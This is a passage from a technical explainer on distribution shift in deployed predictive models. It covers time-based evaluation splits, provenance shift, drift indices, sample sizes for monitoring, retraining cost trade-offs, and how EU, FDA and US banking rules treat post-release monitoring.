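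*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared random and time-based splits on eight industrial datasets, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. It kept the training and test sets the same size under both. Switching to time-based splits changed the ranking of the models, and XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, lost some of its lead over neural networks. The paper also found that 53 of 100 commonly used datasets might drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-based test.

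In a more recent study, *RecallRisk-BERT*, Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026) found a complete reversal. They used 54,165 US medical device recall records to predict how serious each recall was on a three-level scale. In one test they split the records at random, and in another they trained on records from before May 2021 and tested on the rest. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three levels.

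| Model | Random split | Later records |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.856 | 0.358 |
| RecallRisk-BERT (language model trained on two tasks) | 0.852 | 0.458 |
| PubMedBERT (language model trained on one task) | 0.806 | 0.494 |

Always predicting the most common class would score about 0.31 on the full collection, so LightGBM had lost most of its apparent skill. Part of this loss arose because one recall can produce several records, and a random split can put some of them in training and others in the test set. Atalay and Yigit-Sert could not separate this effect from changes in the recalls themselves.

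The gap between random and time-based splits is often much smaller. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured it on 14 datasets with real dates, using the same amount of training data for both splits. The random split raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, but raised it in only 57% of the datasets. On 92 datasets of currency prices, which Roth expected to have no exploitable pattern over time, the average difference was close to zero.

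The result can also depend on the cutoff date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three models that predict ad clicks. At one cutoff, the random split raised the AUC by about 0.014 and made the calibration error look roughly a quarter to a half smaller. At another, the AUC differed by less than 0.001, though one model's calibration error still looked about half its real size. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), the training data came from before the pandemic and the test data from during it, and the share of patients with recorded gastrointestinal problems rose from 26.5% to 53.8%.

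Sorting by date can itself introduce bias. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) covers only finished trials. The recently started trials that had finished were all short, so splitting by start date would have filled the test set with short trials. The researchers sorted the trials by completion date instead.

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, gives the example of two people with the same bank records. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split is appropriate. The other wants to stop new fraud as it happens and needs a time-based split. If the model will serve new hospitals or customers, all the records from one hospital or customer should stay on the same side of the split. On two such datasets, using a random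 split instead changed the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs of models in one and a fifth in the other.

### Provenance shift

Records often come from several sources, and the outcome may be more common in some of them. Suppose one hospital contributes notes that staff picked because they mention drug abuse, while another contributes ordinary notes. A model can learn to recognise the first hospital by its abbreviations and predict drug abuse whenever it sees them. If that hospital later starts sending ordinary notes as well, the model will predict drug abuse too often. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "provenance shift" for this change in the link between a record's source and its outcome.

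Their toolkit lets a developer set the strength of the link. For two sources, Z = 0 and Z = 1, and an outcome Y that is either present (1) or absent (0), the setting is

log α = log₁₀[P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)].

At a setting of 0, the outcome is equally common in both sources. Tan and colleagues trained their models at −0.6, where the outcome was present in about 20% of records from one source and 80% from the other. They then tested the models at settings from −1 to 1, keeping the overall frequency of the outcome and the size of each source fixed. At +0.6 the percentages swap, so the accuracy of a model that predicted the outcome from the source alone would fall from 80% to 20%.

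In one study, researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT on two collections of clinical text. One task was to find mentions of drug abuse in notes from two institutions. The other was to predict death in hospital, with the patient's route of admission as the source. The table gives accuracy on the worst group at +0.6, averaged over five seeds.

| Training method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital |
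|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Worst-group training | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Discarding records until source and outcome are unrelated | 0.87 | 0.47 |

Discarding records did best or tied for best in both tasks, but 47% accuracy is still too low for a hospital to use. The shift did far less damage in the drug-abuse task, perhaps because the notes mention drugs explicitly, while signs that a patient will die are harder to find.

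Among the five copies of the ordinary model, the score on data like the training data did not predict the score after the shift. This does not contradict accuracy on the line, which appears across models with widely different scores, because these five scored almost the same. Accuracy on the worst group did, however, change almost linearly with the log of the setting α, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.97 on the two clinical collections and a third collection of online hate speech. A developer can use this line to estimate how much the link can change before the model falls below an acceptable score.

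The experiments covered only two sources at a time and a shift in one direction. Tan and colleagues advise testing both directions, because the damage may differ between them. Creating the link also reduced the data for the hospital-death task from 16,282 records to 1,697.

### Objections and replies

A stress test covers only changes that someone thought of. A hospital that had tested its sepsis model on new scanners and new laboratories in 2019 would have learned nothing about how the model would perform during COVID-19. Rolling tests help because they include every change that happened during the test period, expected or not. They cannot include later changes, so a model that passes every stress test still needs monitoring after release.

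Developers can tune a model to a stress test, just as they can to a held-out test. Roth found that choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average. In datasets of about 2,000 examples, he estimates that about 90% of that gain was luck. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), models tuned on noise looked skilful on the data used to choose them, but did about as well as chance on later data not used to choose them. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of development and using them only once. Each new month of dated records provides a fresh test, and developers can write new paired inputs for every release.

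Training a model to pass a stress test can be legitimate. If a lender trains its model on pairs of applications that differ only in the day of the week, the model may learn to ignore the day, as the lender intended. But it may learn to ignore only the particular edits used in training, such as a change from Tuesday to Sunday, and still react to a change from Tuesday to Saturday. The final test should therefore use edits that the training did not.

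Some shifted data are unrealistic. Few cameras produce pictures as pixelated as the most extreme test images, and few hospitals see a rate rise from 20% to 80%. Changing one field can also create an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A model that fails only on such cases may still be usable, and fixing it could reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Testing at several strengths of shift, as the provenance toolkit does, shows where the failure begins. The developer can then compare that point with past differences between years or hospitals. If the share of positive records from a source has never moved by more than 10 points, a failure at 15 points is a serious warning, but one at 60 points probably is not.

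## Monitoring and retraining after release

A lender that releases a model after it passes its stress tests can check the first applicants' data the same day, but may need a year to learn which of them default. During that year, it has only indirect evidence of whether the model still works. Even then, the outcomes will be incomplete, because the model helps decide who gets a loan.

### Checks on the inputs

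The quickest check compares recent inputs with the training data. Banks often do this with the *population stability index*. The lender sorts applicants into bins, for example by predicted risk, and compares each bin's share of recent applicants, p, with its share of the training data, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q)·ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over the bins. Suppose 50% of the training applicants were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and this month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The low-risk bin contributes (0.4 − 0.5)·ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.022, the medium bin nothing, and the high-risk bin (0.3 − 0.2)·ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.041. The index is 0.063. By convention, analysts treat a value under 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. This shift would therefore set off no alarm, although the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

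The convention does not depend on the number of applicants. With b bins and n recent applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about (b − 1)/n, provided the training set is much larger. With ten bins and 90 applicants, the index would average 0.1 without any real change. Significance tests, by contrast, can detect changes too small to matter when there are many applicants. With 100,000 applicants, a move from 50/30/20 to 49.5/30/20.5 is statistically significant, but the index is about 0.0002 and the lender has no reason to act.

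A low index is also poor evidence that the model is still accurate. The formula contains only the shares of different inputs, and pure concept shift does not change those. In the lockdown example, the borrowers' files stay the same, so every p equals its q, every logarithm is ln(1) = 0, and the index is zero while accuracy falls from 91.2% to 85%. An index calculated on the model's predictions would also be zero, because the same inputs produce the same predictions.

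Checking each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs combine. In the cow and camel example, half the photographs show grass and half show a cow-like outline. Both shares stay at half when the background's agreement with the label falls from 95% to 50%, so the index for each feature is zero. But the share of photographs in which the two features conflict rises from 23% to 50%. The model is less confident about these photographs (83%, compared with 98.7% when the features agree), so an index calculated on its confidence would be 0.33, well above the alarm level.

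This may help to explain an early result about drift detectors, which test whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared many detectors on images of digits and everyday objects. An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so the detectors first compressed it. The best approach overall was to reduce each image to the outputs of a classifier already trained on the task, then run a simple statistical test on each output.

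Detectors of this kind don't measure whether a shift harms the model. The ageing experiments by Vela and colleagues suggested that the same shift can ruin one model and barely affect another. A lender gets fewer useless alarms if it gives more weight to the features its model relies on, but a shift in one of those features can still be harmless. For example, the model's accuracy goes up if more applicants come from a group it predicts well.

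### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Outcomes are better evidence than inputs, but they arrive late. If the lender counts a loan as bad when the borrower defaults within a year, the newest loans it can use to check the model's predictions are a year old. It can look for earlier signs, such as a missed payment in the first three months, but the relationship between these signs and default can also change. If a government lets borrowers pause repayments, missed payments may disappear from the records while borrowers' finances get worse.

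Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid. If the lender's model overestimates one group's risk and the lender refuses them all, it gets no evidence of the mistake. It can get that evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose 2,520 applicants a year fall in a risk band that the lender would normally refuse, and it approves 120 of them at random. If the model predicted an average default risk of 40% for the band and 36 of the 120 default, the real rate is about 30%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The applicants in this band were therefore less risky on average than the model predicted. The test costs the lender its losses on the 36 defaults, less the interest from the 84 loans that were repaid.

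The 120 applicants need to be chosen at random. If loan officers picked the ones who seemed most trustworthy, the lender would learn little about how often the other 2,400 would default. When the lender retrains, each of the 120 should count 21 times, so that the training data have the right proportion of high-risk applicants.

A model can also alter the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alarm for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the cases. The records then show sepsis in only 20 of the 100 patients, so the alarms appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. The more cases staff prevent, the less accurate the model appears. A model trained on these records would learn to rate such patients as fairly safe, which is how the pneumonia model came to rate asthma patients as low risk.

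Hiding a model's alarms for a few randomly chosen patients would give an undistorted measure of its accuracy, but this is hard to justify once doctors believe that the alarms save lives. A hospital can instead run a new model for some months before showing anyone its alarms, which measures accuracy before staff start reacting to them. The hospital would have to repeat this with each new version. Fraud teams can more easily justify letting a few small suspicious payments through, since they risk only money.

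### How many labelled cases a check needs

Even prompt and complete outcomes are noisy. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time at release and the team wants to notice if accuracy falls to 87%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if accuracy is still 90%, and wants a 90% chance of an alarm if accuracy really has fallen to 87%. The number of labelled cases it needs is

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

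where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The number 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a standard bell curve, and 1.282 the top 10%. With 0.90 and 0.87, the top of the fraction is 0.4935 + 0.4310 = 0.9245. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives about 950 cases. The alarm should go off if the model gets fewer than 840 of them right, or about 88.4%.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed |
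|---|---|
| 89% | 8,000 |
| 87% | 950 |
| 85% | 360 |
| 80% | 100 |

The number of cases needed to detect a fall grows with the inverse square of the fall's size, so small falls take far more cases to detect than large ones. A lender that makes 800 loans a month would need about five weeks to make 950 loans, then another year to learn the last of their outcomes. It would confirm a fall to 87% about 13 months after the fall began. If it relied on a random sample of 1% of applications, it would need 95,000 applications to get 950 cases.

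A drop in a model's performance is harder to notice when the outcome is rare. To notice that a sepsis model now detects 70% of cases instead of 80%, a hospital needs about 155 patients with sepsis. If 2% of its patients have sepsis, it has to follow about 7,750 patients to get that many.

The calculation also assumes that the team tests the model only once. A team that repeats the test every month on new cases has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changes. Dividing the 5% risk across the 12 months keeps the yearly risk within 5% but raises the requirement from 950 cases a month to about 1,660. Most teams will have to choose between frequent checks that detect only large losses and yearly checks that can detect smaller ones.

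### Estimating accuracy without labels

Since labels are slow and expensive to collect, researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from its inputs alone. All of these methods replace the missing labels with an assumption about what has not changed.

The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence, and the two are equal if the model is well calibrated. In the cow and camel example, both are 95% on the training distribution. When the background no longer predicts the label, accuracy falls to 50%, but average confidence falls only to 91%. The estimate misses 41 points of the 45-point drop because the model's confidence still depends on the old link between the background and the label.

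A team that knows how accurate its model is for each group of patients can also estimate the model's current overall accuracy without new labels. It counts how many patients from each group now arrive and weights each group's accuracy by its share of the total. The estimate is exact if covariate shift has changed only the proportions of the groups, and wrong if accuracy within a group has changed.

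Estimated accuracy can depend on which type of shift we assume. For the clinic whose alarms fell from 170 to 114 per 1,000 patients, the estimate is 89.8% under label shift and 91.8% under covariate shift.

A third approach is to train several copies of a model with different random seeds and treat more disagreement between them as a sign of more errors. It fails when the copies make the same mistake, as the CoinRun agents did.

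Even if refined, these methods cannot detect pure concept shift, because they use only the inputs and the model, and neither changes in that case. Their accuracy estimates are most useful for deciding where to spend money on labels, for example by first checking the hospital where estimated accuracy has dropped the most.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Many systems also check each input and send any that look unlike the training data to a person. A detector scores how familiar each input is, often using the model's confidence. The developer sets a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, then measures how many unfamiliar inputs the detector wrongly accepts.

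This check is weaker when a model relies on an unstable feature. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained image networks on Waterbirds, the collection in which birds and backgrounds tend to match. They varied how often the background matched the bird, from 50% (no link) to 90%, and then showed the networks pictures with no bird. Some were empty land and water scenes, and the others were unrelated images, such as house numbers.

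| Background matches the bird | Empty land and water scenes accepted | Unrelated images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 74% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

The last column averages results over three collections of images. The detector accepted more unfamiliar images when the link in training was stronger. The evidence for this is weaker for the empty scenes than for the unrelated images, because the scores for empty scenes varied by about 12 points between the four runs of each experiment, nearly as much as the whole rise.

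The networks labelled 94% of the unfamiliar pictures with a water background as waterbirds, and 81% of those with a land background as landbirds. This suggests that the familiar backgrounds both caused the wrong labels and kept the detector from flagging the pictures.

Choosing a better detector helps, but it solves only part of the problem. Ming and colleagues compared five scoring methods on networks trained with a 70% match. Methods based on the network's internal features accepted fewer than 1% of the unrelated images, compared with 48% for a plain confidence score. On the empty scenes, the best of the five still accepted 58%. In a second task, where the networks had learned to link grey hair with men, the methods accepted 71% to 84% of pictures of bald men. Ming and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that some inputs with the unstable feature and none of the stable ones can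 get arbitrarily high confidence.

These networks were small by today's standards, so the percentages may not hold for larger models trained on far more varied pictures. The mechanism should still apply to any model that relies on the background. A developer can test for it by removing the object from a few hundred ordinary inputs and counting how many the detector accepts. A lender could run the same test with applications that have the usual postcode and loan purpose but a nonsensical income.

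### When to retrain

Once a team knows or suspects that accuracy has fallen, it can adjust the model's probabilities without changing how the model ranks cases (recalibration), or refit the model to newer data (retraining). The team can do either on a fixed schedule, after an alarm, or when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the first two approaches on 1.35 million loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018. They trained an initial model on loans from before 2010, using ten facts about each borrower and loan, then simulated nine years of use. They charged 5 units for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

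| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Update after an alarm | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the calibration error by about a quarter. It did not change the AUC, as expected, because it keeps borrowers in the same order of risk. The calibration error also varied more from year to year than it did without updates, probably because each correction reflected the peculiarities of a single year.

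The alarm policy used a drift score that averaged the changes in the ten inputs. It did nothing when the score was low, recalibrated when the score was moderate and the calibration error was also large, and retrained when the score was high. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice, and it achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining. The stated costs of those updates add up to 7 units, so the total of 12 probably includes the initial training, which was not counted for the policy without updates.

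Rahman and Tabassum conclude that selective updates can keep performance steadier than constant retraining at about a quarter of the cost. The claim about steadiness is the weaker one, because their measure adds up all yearly changes in AUC and calibration error, so a sudden improvement counts against a policy as much as a sudden decline. When they counted only the years in which reliability got worse, yearly retraining was steadier. The confidence intervals for the four policies also overlap, since the study has only nine yearly results for each.

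The alarm policy also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers chose its thresholds using drift scores and model performance from the same nine years on which they tested it. A lender in 2010 could not have done that. The test gave every policy the outcomes of one year's loans in time for the next, although the outcome of a loan made in December is rarely known by January. The policy without updates relied on a model from the years around the financial crisis, so replacing that model once was bound to help. The results come from a single collection of loans.

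The prices decide which policy looks best, and Rahman and Tabassum assumed theirs. A lender can work out its own. Suppose retraining, with testing and approval, costs $30,000. For each month of its age, the model makes five more mistakes a month than a fresh one would, at $200 each. If the lender retrains every T months, its average monthly cost is

30,000/T + 500T.

The first term is the cost of retraining spread over T months. The second is the average monthly cost of the extra mistakes, which cost nothing at first and $1,000·T a month by the end of the period. The total is lowest, at roughly $7,750 a month, when T = √60, or about eight months. Retraining once a year costs $8,500 a month, so the exact schedule matters little near the minimum, but retraining every month costs $30,500 a month.

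The lender can estimate the figure of five mistakes per month of age from a drift matrix by comparing an old model with a fresh one on the same period. A schedule based on this figure suits gradual change. After an abrupt change, the lender can compare the costs again. If the change adds 50 mistakes a month, they cost an extra $10,000 a month, and retraining pays for itself in three months, as long as the new model would avoid those mistakes. Rahman and Tabassum describe a 2024 method by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis that treats each decision to keep or retrain a model as a trade-off between cost and accuracy.

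Retraining on a schedule, and sooner if an alarm goes off, is sensible for most teams. Scheduled retraining also handles changes that the alarm cannot detect, such as pure concept shift, while the alarm shortens the wait after a sudden event.

### What retraining cannot fix

Retraining helps least just after an abrupt change, when the team needs it most. A month after a lockdown starts, a lender's training set covering the last three years contains about 3% lockdown data. If outcomes take a year to observe, the set has no outcomes for loans made during the lockdown. The lender can shorten the window, but a model trained on one month of loans may be worse than the old one. Until the lockdown outcomes are known, the lender may do better to tighten its rules by hand or ask people to review more cases.

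Retraining on new data also does not stop a model from relying on unstable correlations. Suppose a clinic stops marking suspicious moles with violet ink and uses small stickers instead. A model retrained on the new photographs will rely on the stickers instead of the ink. Google's engineers refitted Flu Trends after it missed swine flu, and the new version later overestimated flu for two years.

When a model influences the outcomes it predicts, retraining can make its mistakes permanent. A lender that retrains only on the loans it approved gets no data on whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the theory of performative prediction, repeated retraining can settle on a model that fits the data its own use produces but is far from the best one available.

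Retraining can also introduce new faults, because the new model may differ from the last in ways the held-out test cannot detect. In the invented example of ten loan models, only three met the limit on decisions that change with the day of the week. A lender that retrained every year without repeating the day-of-week test would release about seven failing models in a decade.

Retraining on newer data doesn't fix errors caused by the choice of inputs or prediction target. If the records lack the facts that separate two kinds of patient, newer records of the same type will lack them too. If hospitals train a model to predict billing codes when doctors want to know about infections, the retrained model will still predict billing codes.

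### What the law requires

Regulators in Europe and the United States have begun to address monitoring, but as of December 2026 few of their rules are both binding and specific to AI.

The European Union's AI Act makes *providers*, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, responsible for monitoring it. *Article 72*, in the current text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check that it still complies with the Act. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. The article sets no minimum accuracy, interval between checks or alarm level, so a provider could monitor only the stability index if it can defend that as adequate. The hospitals and lenders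 that run the system usually hold the useful outcome data, so providers will need their cooperation.

These duties will have little practical effect for another year. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, published in its legal database EUR-Lex, that postponed the rules defining high-risk systems and setting their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 72, but until those dates a provider has no requirements to monitor its system against. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

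Under the amended Act, a system already in use when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep an ageing model outside the rules by never redesigning it. Whether it could also retrain the model routinely without having to comply depends on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

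The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Makers of any medical device must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, but a slow loss of accuracy can harm patients without causing any one event that someone would report. The FDA's advice on AI concerns retraining more than monitoring. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a maker include planned updates in its first application to sell a device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker can then make those updates without a new application for each one, while changes outside the plan may still need one. This makes retraining easier for companies that decide in advance what they will change.

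The FDA's broader recommendations for managing AI devices throughout their lives are less settled. In July 2026, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) was still a draft, marked as non-binding and not for implementation. The final version is on the agency's "B-list" of guidance it plans to publish if resources allow. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper sets no current expectations, but it raises the possibility that makers will have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product as well as the product itself. This matters if another company can update that model.

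Independent measurement of AI medical devices in use is only starting. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical equipment, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for these devices, of which the FDA has authorised more than 1,600. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from US hospitals and publish the results in a public tool. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the first full year of results is unlikely before 2028.

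In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes the two kinds of check that a lender needs. Ongoing monitoring evaluates whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the errors stay outside the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

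The new guidance is not enforceable as a rule. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A large bank therefore has official advice on monitoring decision trees that score borrowers, but has to set its own controls if it uses a language model instead. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these newer systems.
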